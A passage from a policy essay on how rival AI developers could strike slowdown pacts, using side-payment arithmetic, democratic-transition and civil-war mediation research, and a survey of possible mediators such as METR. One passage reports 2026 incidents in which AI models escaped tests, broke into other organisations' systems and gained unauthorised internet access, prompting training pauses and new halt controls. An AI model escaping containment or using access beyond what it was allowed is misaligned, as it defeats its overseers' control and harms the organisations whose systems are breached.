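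Real labs would disagree about the odds, but with a 20% risk of disaster, some payment will satisfy both as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning the race add up to no more than 125%. If each lab puts its chance at 60%, any payment from 28 to 32 works, but at 65% no payment does. The labs also have to believe the race is dangerous, because if both think it is perfectly safe, the pact creates no gain for them to share.

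The example includes only two labs, but if the second-placed lab can earn 22 by agreeing to slow down, a third company has a reason to start racing in the hope of a similar offer. Paying a rival to compete less also looks a lot like what competition law forbids, which a later section discusses.

### Why the timing of the payment matters

The leader would probably prefer to pay out of its winnings. Since it has an 80% chance of winning under the pact, a promise of 27.5 from the prize is worth 22 on average, if the laggard believes it. But if the leader wins and breaks its promise, the laggard, like the general who gave up power for an amnesty, has no way to retaliate.

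Making the promise bigger doesn't help much, and it gives the leader more to gain by breaking its word. If the laggard thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the leader will pay, the leader has to promise 60 to make the offer worth the minimum of 12. If the laggard puts the chance below 15%, even a promise of the entire prize is worth too little.

If the leader pays the 22 in advance, the laggard no longer has to trust the leader, but the leader has to trust the laggard, which keeps the money whatever it does next. If the laggard complies, it can expect 42 in total, and if it goes back to racing, it can expect 54. A larger payment would raise both figures equally, so it would make the laggard more willing to sign but no more likely to comply.

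Escrow deals with both problems. A neutral third party holds the 22, pays it to the laggard if the laggard complies, and returns it to the leader otherwise. The laggard then gets 32 from cheating instead of 42. But the leader has to raise the money before it has won anything, which is hard for a company that spends everything it can raise on chips. The third party also needs a reliable way to tell whether the laggard has complied. Monthly instalments are a cheaper substitute that limits either side's loss to about a month's payment.

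The labs could also swap shares, with each giving the other the same percentage of its stock. A 20% swap would be enough to make the laggard willing to sign, because it could then expect 32 under the pact, the same as without a deal. But once it owned the shares, it could expect 35.2 from racing, so it would be tempted to break the pact. The swap has to reach about 27% before the laggard does better by complying. At 30%, it expects 38 under the pact and 36.8 if the race resumes, which gives it a small incentive to keep the agreement.

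| Form of the transfer | Value to the laggard if it complies | Value if it signs and then races |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of payment after victory, which the leader breaks | 20 | 32 |
| Payment of 22 on signing | 42 | 54 |
| Payment of 22 held in escrow | 42 | 32 |
| Swap of 30% of shares | 38 | 36.8 |

The last column assumes that the leader starts racing again too. If the laggard could cheat for months without the leader noticing, its gain would be larger than these figures.

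Shares are more secure than a promise because courts protect minority shareholders and can stop a company from cancelling their stock. Spain's generals had no such protection. But a leading developer that wanted to cheat could still dilute the laggard's stake by issuing new shares, or move its most profitable work into another company.

### What AI developers and governments could offer

Most of these devices have some counterpart in AI, but hardly any of the existing ones reward a developer for restraint.

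| Device | What exists | What is only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | A nonprofit foundation with a large stake in OpenAI | A binding promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits |
| Help for a rival | A conditional promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter | Terms on which one company would actually stop and help another |
| Shared computing | Public programmes for researchers, and commercial deals between rivals | A guaranteed supply for a developer that slows down |
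| Legal safe harbour | Limited defences in some state laws | Federal protection from lawsuits in return for safety measures |
| Federal pre-emption | An executive order that directs lawsuits against state AI laws | An act of Congress that overrides those laws |
| Benefit sharing with states | Small training and access programmes | A guaranteed share of the gains for countries that accept limits |

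In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a binding contract in which a developer agrees to donate part of its profits if they ever reach a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. The best time to sign is early, while every company thinks such profits are unlikely and the promise costs little. No leading developer is known to have signed one. As designed, the clause would do little for a developer that fell behind, since the money would go to humanity in general. To work as a side payment, it would have to reserve a portion for rivals that had held back.

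OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap would go to its nonprofit parent. A restructuring in October 2025 replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company, with a right to more if the share price rose enough. The nonprofit may well do better this way, but the restructuring shows that a company can renegotiate a promise about distant profits once those profits start to look likely. A rival that had slowed down in return for the promise might have had no say in the new terms.

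In its charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It described a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and it has never announced that one was. Anthropic's leaders have predicted very powerful AI within about two years, but the two companies still compete.

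In the example above, a laggard that kept this promise would give up a race worth 32 to it and get nothing back. The charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", which could include payment, but it doesn't require any rival to pay. The promise therefore depends on OpenAI caring more about a safe outcome than about winning, just when winning would be worth the most. It would be much easier to believe if OpenAI and its rivals agreed in advance on what would trigger the promise, who would decide whether that had happened, and how much OpenAI would be paid.

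A leading developer could compensate a laggard with computing time, supplied month by month and withdrawn if the laggard cheats. Some computing power is already shared. Since 2024 an American pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource, has given researchers access to it. Rivals also trade with each other. Anthropic, for example, rents large numbers of Google's chips. But the laggard needs computing power to race, so the agreement would have to limit it to uses such as serving existing customers or safety research, and somebody would have to check how it was used.

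**Legal safe harbours** are the nearest thing to an amnesty. A Texas law that took effect in 2026 offers some protection to companies that follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a federal bill that would shield developers from some lawsuits if they published enough information about their models. A safe harbour could make developers less careful because it covers future accidents, whereas Uruguay's amnesty covered crimes that officers had already committed. Congress could reduce that danger by protecting only companies that kept the pact and passed independent audits. It could not protect them from foreign courts, just as Uruguay's legislators could not protect the officers.

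**Federal pre-emption.** Developers have lobbied hard for a single national rule to replace differing state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but a president can't repeal them on his own. Pre-emption could be a valuable side payment, because companies want it and only Congress can grant it in full. But if Congress overrode the states first and relied on voluntary promises afterwards, the companies would keep the benefit even if they broke those promises, as with the payment of 22 on signing. A law that restored the states' powers whenever federal safety duties lapsed would work more like escrow.

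**Benefit sharing with states.** Countries without a leading developer may also want something in return for accepting limits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set a precedent by promising help with peaceful nuclear energy to countries that renounced nuclear weapons. Proposals for AI include access to models, computing power and a share of the profits. So far governments and companies have mostly offered training and modest access programmes, which cost little and would not persuade a country that seriously hoped to catch up.

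### How guarantees become privileges

A guarantee that persuades someone to give up power can also make it hard to take away what they have left. Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, counted 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them, the new democracy began with a constitution written by a dictatorship. The democracies later annulled only 26 of those constitutions.

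Such constitutions often last because their own provisions make them hard to change. They may require a large majority for any amendment and give the old elite enough seats to block one. They also help the old elite coordinate, since Weingast's point about clear limits applies to generals and landowners as much as to citizens. After an attack on one clause, all of them can see that the clauses protecting them may be next.

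General Augusto Pinochet's regime wrote Chile's constitution in 1980, ten years before the country returned to democracy. It contained several kinds of guarantee. An amnesty covered political crimes committed between 1973 and 1978. The armed forces automatically received 10% of copper revenues. Nine appointed senators sat with 26 elected ones, and former presidents, including Pinochet, could serve for life. The Santiago area had nearly half of Chile's people but elected only two senators. The president couldn't dismiss the commanders of the armed forces without permission from a council on which those commanders and the police held most of the seats.

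Chile abolished the appointed senators only in 2005. Elected governments have amended the constitution heavily, but it remains in force because voters rejected proposed replacements in 2022 and 2023. In *Why elites sometimes undo their own constitutional privileges*, Rojas, Menaldo and Albertus use Chile to explain why conservative parties sometimes help to dismantle rules that favour them. An unexpected shock can make reform so popular that these parties would rather join it than be seen to resist. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can plan when such a shock will happen.

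These privileges appear to affect who benefits from democracy. Albertus and Menaldo (2013) found more redistribution in democracies that wrote their own constitutions than in those that kept one from the outgoing elite. The constitution may not be the cause, since an elite powerful enough to impose one can also resist redistribution by other means. They used statistical methods intended to address this problem, but these rest on assumptions that are hard to test.

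The count of 80 is also a rough guide to the problem, because it is based on who wrote each constitution, not how much harm it did. Informal deals and ordinary laws can entrench people too. Venezuela replaced its inherited constitution in 1961, but the parties went on sharing out jobs for decades. Uruguay's democracy of 1985 is not counted as having inherited a dictatorship's constitution, yet its officers still got immunity.

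In another example, Brazil's military regime and civilian politicians negotiated a gradual transition between 1974 and 1985. In Encarnación's summary, Frances Hagopian argues that their pacts left Brazil's democracy with "birth defects". Traditional politicians kept their patronage networks and the electoral rules that favoured powerful regional elites, and the 1988 constitution did little to restrain the army.

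Encarnación replies that Spain made even more use of pacts and ended up with a healthy democracy. The politicians who negotiated the Moncloa accords did not become a permanent ruling class. The governing party collapsed within five years, the Communists never won much support, and the party that took power in 1996 had not existed during the transition. In his view, pacts are neutral and their effects depend on who takes part. Spain's left-wing parties had strong ties to workers and could insist on a fair share of the benefits, while Brazil's negotiations excluded the left.

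This argument is convincing against the claim that pacts always damage democracy, but it is a weaker guide for other countries because Spain is one case and, as Encarnación acknowledges, its parties grew out of an unusual history. The type of side payment may also matter. Spain's workers mostly received money and public services, which gave them no veto over later reforms. Chile's armed forces received seats and vetoes, which they and their allies could use to protect everything else they had.

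### What an AI pact might lock in

The most likely privilege is market position. In the worked example, the pact raised the leader's chance of winning from 60% to 80% just by freezing the race. Capping each company's computing power at its current level would have much the same effect. Side payments might persuade the laggard to accept this, but they would not compensate companies that don't exist yet or customers who would have benefited from more competition.

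Companies might also gain lasting control over the rules. If the signatories write the safety standards and appoint the auditors, they can choose requirements that they already meet and that a newcomer could not afford. Requiring every signatory to agree to any change would give each of them a veto, much like Chile's supermajorities. Valenzuela (1990) argues in *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings* that guarantees that make it possible to install an elected government may have to be removed before democracy can work properly. An AI pact could likewise slow the race but leave a few companies with powers that make a stronger agreement impossible later.

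Money is usually a safer side payment than power. A developer that receives a fixed sum for slowing down may be richer than it should be, but the payment gives it no formal right to block later rules. It could still spend the money on lobbying.

Putting expiry dates on guarantees would also help. South Africa's negotiators used a "sunset clause" to protect white officials' jobs for a limited time. But a temporary guarantee is worth less to the party that needs it, and Uruguay's officers would hardly have given up power for a five-year amnesty. An AI developer's fears are more limited. It mainly needs to know that it won't be ruined while it holds back, so its protection could end when the limits on its progress do.

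## What brings rivals to the table, and what makes a mediator credible

Money and guarantees help only once rivals are willing to talk, and most would rather win than negotiate. *Ripeness* (Zartman, 2000) argues that rivals start to negotiate seriously when they hold two beliefs at once. The first is that they are in a mutually hurting stalemate, a deadlock that hurts both sides, though not always equally, and that neither can break by escalating. The second is that there is a way out, because the other side also seems willing to look for a settlement. They may then accept proposals they have ignored for years.

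In November 1989 El Salvador's guerrillas launched the largest offensive of the civil war and fought their way into the capital, but they failed to bring down the government or start a popular uprising. The UN mediator, Álvaro de Soto, thought the offensive convinced the guerrillas that they could not win and the country's elites that the army could not protect them. A party that no longer expects to win power gives up little by agreeing to limits on that power.

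Early theorists of transitions put more weight on uncertainty about who will win, which gives both sides a reason to protect the loser. Suppose unlimited power is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, while under agreed limits the winner gets 7 and the loser gets 4. A party that puts its chance of winning at 50% expects 5.5 with limits and 5 without, so it prefers limits. Above about 57%, it prefers no limits. If both sides put their own chances at 60%, both refuse limits, even though they can't both be right. McFaul blamed this overconfidence for the failures in evenly balanced post-communist countries.

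The two conditions can occur separately. South Africa's white government could be almost certain of losing an election under universal suffrage, so uncertainty about the winner does little to explain why it negotiated. In Zartman's account, both sides saw a stalemate because they expected a catastrophe, rather than because of the casualties they had already suffered.

### Recognising a stalemate in time

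Several scholars have objected that the idea of a ripe moment is circular, because a moment is judged ripe by whether talks follow. Zartman replies that researchers can look for evidence of ripeness before anyone knows whether talks will follow, in casualty figures and in what leaders say about their prospects. He also describes a ripe moment as necessary for serious talks but not sufficient, so one that passes without talks doesn't refute the theory.

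This answers the charge of circularity, but Zartman accepts that the theory cannot predict when a stalemate will appear. Whether one exists depends only on whether the parties believe it does, however weak or strong the evidence. Experienced diplomats disagree about particular cases. In June 1991 US Secretary of State James Baker visited Belgrade and decided that Yugoslavia's leaders did not yet feel enough urgency for serious talks. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the Bosnian peace, called that "a crucial misreading".

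Pain can also make people more stubborn. During the hostage crisis that began in 1979, the United States put pressure on Iran so that holding the hostages would become too painful. Zartman cites research suggesting that Iran's leaders saw the pressure as proof that America had not repented, and so as a justification for holding out. The theory is therefore most useful as a warning against expecting much from talks between parties who still think they can win.

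### Whether AI developers are stuck

In 2026, AI developers' models escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

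But a painful problem is a stalemate only if the parties think they can't escape it alone, and OpenAI evidently thought it could fix its own controls and keep competing. It resumed work with its frontier training cut off from the live internet and with a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The burden was also uneven, because although Anthropic and Meta had incidents of their own, OpenAI's twelve days without training gave every rival time to catch up or pull ahead.

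Company leaders' statements are better evidence of a stalemate, since Zartman's test depends on what the parties believe. Rival chief executives quickly endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, which suggests they had already been thinking about it. But Zartman warns that parties sometimes negotiate only to gain a breathing space or in response to outside pressure. Companies that fear a crackdown have good reason to sound worried whether or not they want limits.

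A developer may also call for regulation while conceding very little. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) asks Congress to require annual audits, reports of serious incidents and, eventually, a government evaluation of the most capable models before release. But the government could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The plan would also override state laws on the same risks and tighten export controls to protect America's lead in computing power. These would be real obligations, but a company that found the race unbearable would probably ask for more. OpenAI wrote the plan before its autumn pause and may have changed its position since.

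The developers look more uncertain than deadlocked. Several could plausibly win, and their continued spending suggests they know it. That could change if they all came to believe nobody can win safely, much as the prospect of catastrophe persuaded both sides in South Africa to negotiate.

In the earlier model of two developers, the worst result for either is to hold back while the other races. If both believed a race would destroy them, the worst result would be for both to race, and each would rather give way than let that happen. Game theorists call this chicken. A deal becomes more attractive, but each side is also tempted to keep racing in the hope that the other will give way first.

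### Whether an agreement has to wait for a crisis

A disaster might convince developers and governments that they are stuck, if they don't think so already. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that lasting international regimes seldom come from foresight alone. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, and to the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold.

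The response to the financial crisis was probably so extensive partly because the harm hit all the major economies at once and experts understood how it spread. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 also already existed, so governments did not have to create institutions during the emergency.

The other two detailed cases are less encouraging. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded ransoms. It disrupted hospitals in Britain, which then reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but very little changed internationally because no institution had the jurisdiction or a plan. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by the official count, and governments still responded mostly on their own.

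Only one of the three crises that Wilkinson and colleagues examine closely produced a strong international regime, which gives little reason to rely on the next crisis to do so. The paper also starts from crises, so it can't show how often governments reach agreement without them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any country had stationed one there. Wilkinson and colleagues argue more convincingly that crises produce better rules if the preparation has already been done. They recommend drafting treaty texts in advance and giving government AI institutes the authority to act in an emergency.

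The incidents of 2026 resemble WannaCry more than the financial crisis. The damage was limited and technical, and it hit some major players harder than others. The response was also similar, with repairs at individual companies and a voluntary Accord. Waiting for a larger AI crisis would be reckless because, although it might produce a stronger agreement, it might also do irreversible harm or leave one developer too far ahead to need a deal.

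### Whose warnings a party believes

Rivals who are ready to talk may still not believe each other. A mediator, an outsider who helps the parties reach an agreement but need not enforce it, can sometimes convince them of things they would not believe from an opponent.

In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri that Britain would fight. Galtieri wrongly replied that it would not. In June 1999, after three months of NATO bombing, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade to see the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević. The Russians told Milošević to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

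Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, attributes the difference to the mediators' sympathies. Haig favoured Britain, so he would have wanted Argentina to withdraw even if Britain had been bluffing. Russia favoured Serbia and did not want it to give ground unnecessarily. More surprisingly, Kydd argues that a mediator who favours neither side has the same problem as Haig. If she only wants to prevent a war, she will tell each side that the other is determined to fight, because any concession makes peace more likely.

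A mediator can be more credible if she moderately favors the party she advises. Suppose she would lose 10 if war broke out. Based on private evidence, she estimates either a 10% or a 70% chance that the opponent will fight unless it gets a concession. If she has no other interest in the dispute, she will advise a concession in both cases, so the party learns nothing from her advice. Now suppose she also gains 3 if the party stands firm and gets its way. At 10%, standing firm is worth 1.7 to her, so she recommends it. At 70%, it is worth −6.1, so she recommends a concession, and the party has reason to believe her. If she gained 30 instead of 3, she would recommend standing firm in both cases, and the party would again learn nothing from her advice.

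An opponent's friend can be a useful mediator. Kydd (2002), in an early draft of *Which Side Are You On?*, points out that NATO wanted a mediator who was biased against it, because only such a mediator could convince Serbia that NATO was serious.

The theory covers only one part of a mediator's work, and one pair of cases is weak evidence for it. Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia was no longer on Serbia's side by June 1999 and the threat of invasion was not important. The mediator also needs her own sources of information, because a party that would bluff to its opponent will bluff to her too.

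### Who can vouch for a rival

A mediator may also have to reassure two sides that want to cooperate but fear being cheated. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005) shows that a different kind of mediator can do this. She must be what Kydd calls exploitation averse, meaning that she would rather see no deal than see either side cheat the other.

Suppose a mediator thinks there is a 40% chance that a party will cheat. If she says so, the deal fails and she gets nothing. If she vouches for the party, she has a 60% chance of a successful deal, worth 10 to her. A mediator who doesn't mind whether anyone is cheated will always vouch, so the other side learns nothing from her approval. If a deal that ends in cheating is worth −20 to her, vouching is worth −2 on average, and she gives a warning instead. She would still vouch for a party with only a 10% chance of cheating, because that is worth 7 on average.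 Her approval is therefore evidence that the party is unlikely to cheat.

A mediator also loses credibility if she fears conflict too much. If a successful deal were worth 50 to her, she would vouch for the doubtful party after all. In the published version of the argument, Kydd (2006) concludes that a mediator who builds trust must care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and not fear conflict too much. A reputation for honesty can make up for some bias if she expects to work with the parties again. Merchants at medieval fairs relied on private judges who kept records of which traders had broken their contracts, and a judge who lied for a friend would have lost the merchants' trust.

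The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks. Persuading a party to make a painful concession takes a mediator who is on its side, whereas vouching for a rival's promise takes one who would hate to see either party cheated. One mediator will often struggle to do both.

### What the statistics show

Studies of real mediation disagree about bias. Burcu Savun's 2008 study of international conflicts found that mediators did better when they knew more about the disputants and when they were biased. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (Menninga, 2024) explains that Savun distinguished absolute bias, a mediator's leaning towards one side considered alone, from relative bias, which compares its ties to both sides. Savun argued that relative bias matters more. Isak Svensson's 2007 study of civil wars found that mediators who favoured the government made an agreement more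 likely, while those who favoured the rebels made no difference.

By contrast, Beber (2012) argues in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. Beber adds that the mediators most likely to settle a dispute tend not to volunteer, so those in the data are not a representative sample of those who could have tried.

Some of the disagreement may disappear when several mediators work together. Menninga studied mediation in civil wars between 1989 and 2005, almost half of which involved more than one mediator. Teams that included a friend of each side were more likely to produce an agreement, but only if the team was small. *Leanings and Dealings*, a study of mediation by international organisations between 1975 and 2004, similarly found that organisations whose members supported both sides did better than those whose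 members had no interest in the conflict. Leverage over trade also helped.

These studies cover different wars and define bias differently. Kydd calls a mediator unbiased if she doesn't care which settlement the parties choose, while other researchers call a mediator neutral if she prefers something in the middle. Mediators also tend to get the hardest disputes, as outsiders did in the elections that Dewal and colleagues studied. A signed agreement doesn't necessarily bring peace. Menninga found that a balanced team also affected whether the violence stopped, but not in the way she expected from the theory.

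The value of a mediator's knowledge is less disputed than the value of a mediator's bias. In *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation*, Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels argue that experienced diplomats who know the country, the combatants and its civil society are harder to mislead. On balance, the evidence favours well-informed mediators with ties to both sides over those with no stake in the dispute.

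### Kenya and Tunisia

Kenya's electoral commission declared President Mwai Kibaki the winner of the December 2007 election. His rival, Raila Odinga, said the result was fraudulent, and more than 1,100 people died in the violence that followed. The African Union sent a panel led by Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, with Graça Machel of Mozambique and Benjamin Mkapa, a former president of Tanzania. The panel brokered an agreement in 41 days. Kibaki remained president, Odinga became prime minister, and their parties divided the cabinet equally.

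The panel did not know who had won the election, and it avoided making the deal depend on who had. A UN election expert explained to the negotiators why a recount or a new vote would be slow and risky, which made sharing power look like the best solution. An official inquiry later concluded that nobody could establish the true result. Annan could not coerce either side himself, but the United States, Britain and the European Union threatened to bar obstructive politicians from entering their territory. He also insisted that other would-be mediators not interfere.

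When the talks stalled in late February, he suspended them and went directly to Kibaki and Odinga with President Kikwete of Tanzania. Kikwete could tell Kibaki from experience that a president can work with a prime minister. Advice to give up power may be easier to take from a fellow president, as Kydd's first result suggests.

The coalition lasted its full term, until the March 2013 election, and produced a new constitution in 2010. But parliament refused to create a special court to deliver the promised justice for the violence, and Annan passed a list of suspects to the International Criminal Court. Two of the people it charged, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, won the 2013 election together, and the cases against them later collapsed.

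Tunisia's mediators came from inside the country. In 2013 gunmen assassinated two left-wing politicians, and the assembly that was writing the constitution suspended its work. The trade union federation (UGTT), the employers' federation, the human rights league and the bar association then led talks between the governing Islamist party, Ennahda, and its mostly secular opponents. Under their plan, Ennahda handed power to a neutral government and the assembly finished the constitution, which it adopted in January 2014.

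The union had proposed a national dialogue in 2012, but Ennahda had stayed away. By the autumn of 2013, the killings had brought huge protests, and Egypt's army had overthrown an elected Islamist president. The proposal was much the same, but the alternatives looked far worse, as Zartman's theory would predict.

The union knew the politicians personally and had members across the country. It was hardly neutral, since many of its activists sided with Ennahda's opponents. Ennahda might have dismissed a warning from the union if it could not have followed through by calling a general strike, as it had after both assassinations. The union's partnership with the employers also made it harder to portray the plan as a left-wing plot.

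*Lessons and Pitfalls of Transitions to Democracy* (Cammett, 2016) credits the union with keeping Tunisia's transition on track, but also stresses a bargain between Ennahda's leader, Rachid Ghannouchi, and his main secular rival, Beji Caid Essebsi. It adds that Tunisia's army, unlike Egypt's, had no large business interests to protect. So the mediators had some advantages they didn't create.

Tunisia's settlement lasted seven and a half years, until President Kais Saied dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament in July 2021. He replaced the constitution a year later. Saied had won office in 2019 as an independent and had taken no part in the 2013 deal. Many Tunisians, tired of a weak economy and quarrelling parties, welcomed his move. An organisation that can punish a breach protects an agreement only while it is willing to do so. The union could still call strikes, but it gave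 Saied cautious support at first, and its later opposition didn't reverse what he had done.

Kenya's panel relied mostly on foreign pressure and Tunisia's mediators mostly on domestic pressure. Neither relied on moral authority alone, which had not always been enough for the Catholic Church in Iakovlev's cases.

### Who could mediate between AI developers

None of the obvious candidates combines knowledge, leverage and independence from the race.

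| Candidate | Whom it favours | What it can learn | What it can offer or withhold | What it gains from the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | American companies over Chinese ones | Test results that companies share, and intelligence on foreign rivals | Contracts, export licences, support for new laws | A lead over China |
| British government | Allies and investors, including American companies | Results of its own tests on some models before release | Expertise, a place to negotiate, access to a medium-sized market | Investment and jobs |
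| UN scientific panel | No company | Mostly published research | An authoritative account of the risks | Very little |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members, who are developers | What members choose to share | Membership and technical standards | Its members' profits |
| Independent evaluators | Usually the more cautious developers | Some of what employees can see | A public endorsement or warning | Work, influence and sometimes income |

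The White House could credibly warn developers that Congress was about to impose harsh rules unless they agreed on limits, because Trump opposes federal AI legislation. The same warning from a campaigner for regulation would sound like a bluff. But the White House would be a poor judge of whether one American developer was cheating another, since secret rapid progress by either might help the United States stay ahead of China. Chinese developers would hardly trust the White House at all.

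Britain has less to gain from the race, has technical expertise in its AI Security Institute, and hosts the headquarters of Google DeepMind. In March, Wilkinson and colleagues described the British government as putting innovation and American investment ahead of regulation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since called for humans to keep control of AI and proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. The institute began with £100 million for two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than major private labs spend in a week. Britain could probably bring the parties together, but it has little leverage over a company that leaves the talks.

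The UN's panel of 40 experts favours no company, but it can't inspect any of them. It might be more useful before talks begin than during them. Zartman thinks outsiders can help the parties see that they are in a stalemate. The panel would do that if it published a report that persuaded rival governments that nobody could win the race safely.

The Frontier Model Forum knows its members well and could host the regular meetings that the Accord calls for. But its members fund it, so it would struggle to accuse one of them of cheating. Tunisia's employers' federation also represented an interest group, but it mediated alongside a union that was normally its opponent.

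Independent evaluators come closest to the trust-building mediator that Kydd describes. In October Anthropic announced that it would give six staff from the evaluator METR access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, though it can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR therefore works inside two of the leading rivals and, if both agreed, could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping a promise.

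Evaluators have their own biases. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, for example, which OpenAI might reasonably consider if Goodfire ever had to judge between the two developers. Less obviously, many evaluators fear an uncontrolled race more than almost anything else. Like the mediator who valued a deal at 50, they could be tempted to overlook a doubtful case to preserve a pact. Publishing their methods and a record of how their past judgements turned out would make that harder.

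Developers would probably do better with a small team of mediators than with any one mediator. Evaluators could supply the information, and a government could supply the pressure and the legal permission. If Chinese developers took part, the team would also need a member they trusted. Nobody on this team could stop the work, as Tunisia's union did. The developers' own researchers could, but no organisation represents them across companies. Evaluators are in a weaker position still, because they depend on access that the companies granted voluntarily and could withdraw after a damaging report.

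## Detecting and punishing violations

An evaluator inside an AI company can report that the company has broken an agreement, but someone else has to punish the company. Research on civil wars offers the most direct evidence of how much this matters. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) examined 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990. The two sides held formal talks in 17 of them and drafted at least a ceasefire in 16, but only eight wars ended in a settlement the parties carried out. An outside power had agreed to enforce six of those eight settlements, and no settlement with an outside enforcer failed. Only two of the other 11 negotiations succeeded.

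### Why disarming calls for a guarantor

When a civil war ends in a compromise, the two sides have to live in one country with one army. Each must eventually give up its separate forces, after which it can neither defend itself nor punish a broken promise. Disarming in stages only postpones that moment. Both sides know this, so they may go on fighting even after settling the issues they fought over. States that make peace can take their armies home. Walter thinks this is why 55% of wars between states ended at the negotiating table in those years, compared with 20% of civil wars.

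Robert Mugabe, who led one of the guerrilla armies in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), told an interviewer in 1977 that he would rather control the army and leave Ian Smith, the white leader, every seat in parliament than win a majority while Smith kept the army. The guerrillas signed a peace agreement in 1979 only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them there until a new government was in place. The agreement also put many of the guerrillas' assembly points near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia so the fighters could escape if the Rhodesian army attacked.

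Walter argues that a guarantor is credible only if it has its own interest in upholding the agreement, enough force to punish whichever side breaks it, and a way to show that it will act, such as stationing troops where an attack would begin. The guarantor also has to keep its forces in place. In Laos, outside forces withdrew after the 1973 ceasefire, and the fighting soon resumed.

Walter's figures come from wars, and most transitions to democracy don't involve one. Solidarity, for example, had no army to disband in 1989. The figures therefore can't show that a political pact needs an outside enforcer.

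A developer that pauses a training run keeps its chips, staff and existing models, and could resume within days of learning that a rival had cheated. It is more like a state that has brought its army home than a rebel movement that has disarmed. It would be as exposed as the rebels only if the agreement made it give up its chips or delete its models, or if a few months of cheating could give a rival a lead that nobody could close.

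### How strong the civil-war evidence is

Some of Walter's coding choices make guarantees look more effective than they were. She counted massive foreign ground forces as a guarantee if they brought peace, which builds some of the success into the definition. She also counted Lebanon's 1976 agreement as a success, although historians usually date the end of the civil war there to 1990.

Guarantors can also choose easy cases. Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, found that outsiders are more likely to offer a guarantee when they believe the two sides already prefer a settlement to more fighting, so some of Walter's six agreements might have held without a guarantee.

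Even so, if guarantees made no difference, chance would produce a split as lopsided as Walter's only about once in 400 times. Her two exceptions, Colombia and Yemen, also fit the theory. In both countries, neither side had a disciplined army of its own to disband, so neither had to become defenceless for a time.

*Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether guarantees need to be backed by force, and puts more weight on liberal reforms that made former enemies less dangerous to each other. When El Salvador's guerrillas disarmed in 1992, the UN observers and police monitoring them had no mandate to fight for either side. The government cut its army and created a new civilian police force at the same time, and when the government fell behind, the guerrillas slowed their disarmament.

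The Salvadoran case also shows the limits of monitoring. In May 1993 an explosion in Nicaragua's capital exposed a large store of weapons that the guerrillas had hidden from the UN. They admitted to having many others, kept as insurance because they didn't trust the army. The peace survived, and they handed over the rest for destruction. Walter could fairly reply that the guerrillas had behaved as her theory predicts, and that the UN found out only by accident.

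Elsewhere monitoring had mixed results. Dwyer contrasts Angola in 1991 with Mozambique in 1992. In both countries the parties had signed comprehensive agreements and the UN had promised to verify that both sides demobilised, but Mozambique had peace for about twenty years while Angola went back to war. Promising force isn't always enough either. In 1998 West African states promised to enforce a peace agreement in Guinea-Bissau but sent only a few hundred troops, and rebels overthrew the president the following May.

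### Sharing power as a substitute for force

Power sharing can also protect a party that has disarmed. The weakest guarantee in Walter's study was a personal promise by Ethiopia's emperor to Sudanese rebels in 1972. It came with some of the most detailed power-sharing terms, which gave the rebels' region its own government and tax revenue and had northerners and southerners each supply half of the army's southern command.

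The political scientists Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie studied 38 negotiated settlements of civil wars between 1945 and 1998. All but one included some form of power sharing, according to Graham, Miller and Strøm (2016), in *Powersharing and Democratic Survival*. Hartzell and Hoddie also found that peace was more likely to last when a settlement combined several forms, such as shares of political office and economic resources, regional autonomy, and places in the army. This may be partly because a movement strong enough to win all four concessions may also be strong enough to deter an attack.

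Graham and colleagues asked which of these institutions help a democracy survive. They recorded 19 rules in 180 countries from 1975 to 2010 and found that the rules formed three clusters:

- Inclusive rules give groups guaranteed seats, offices or vetoes. They helped democracies survive only after a recent civil conflict.
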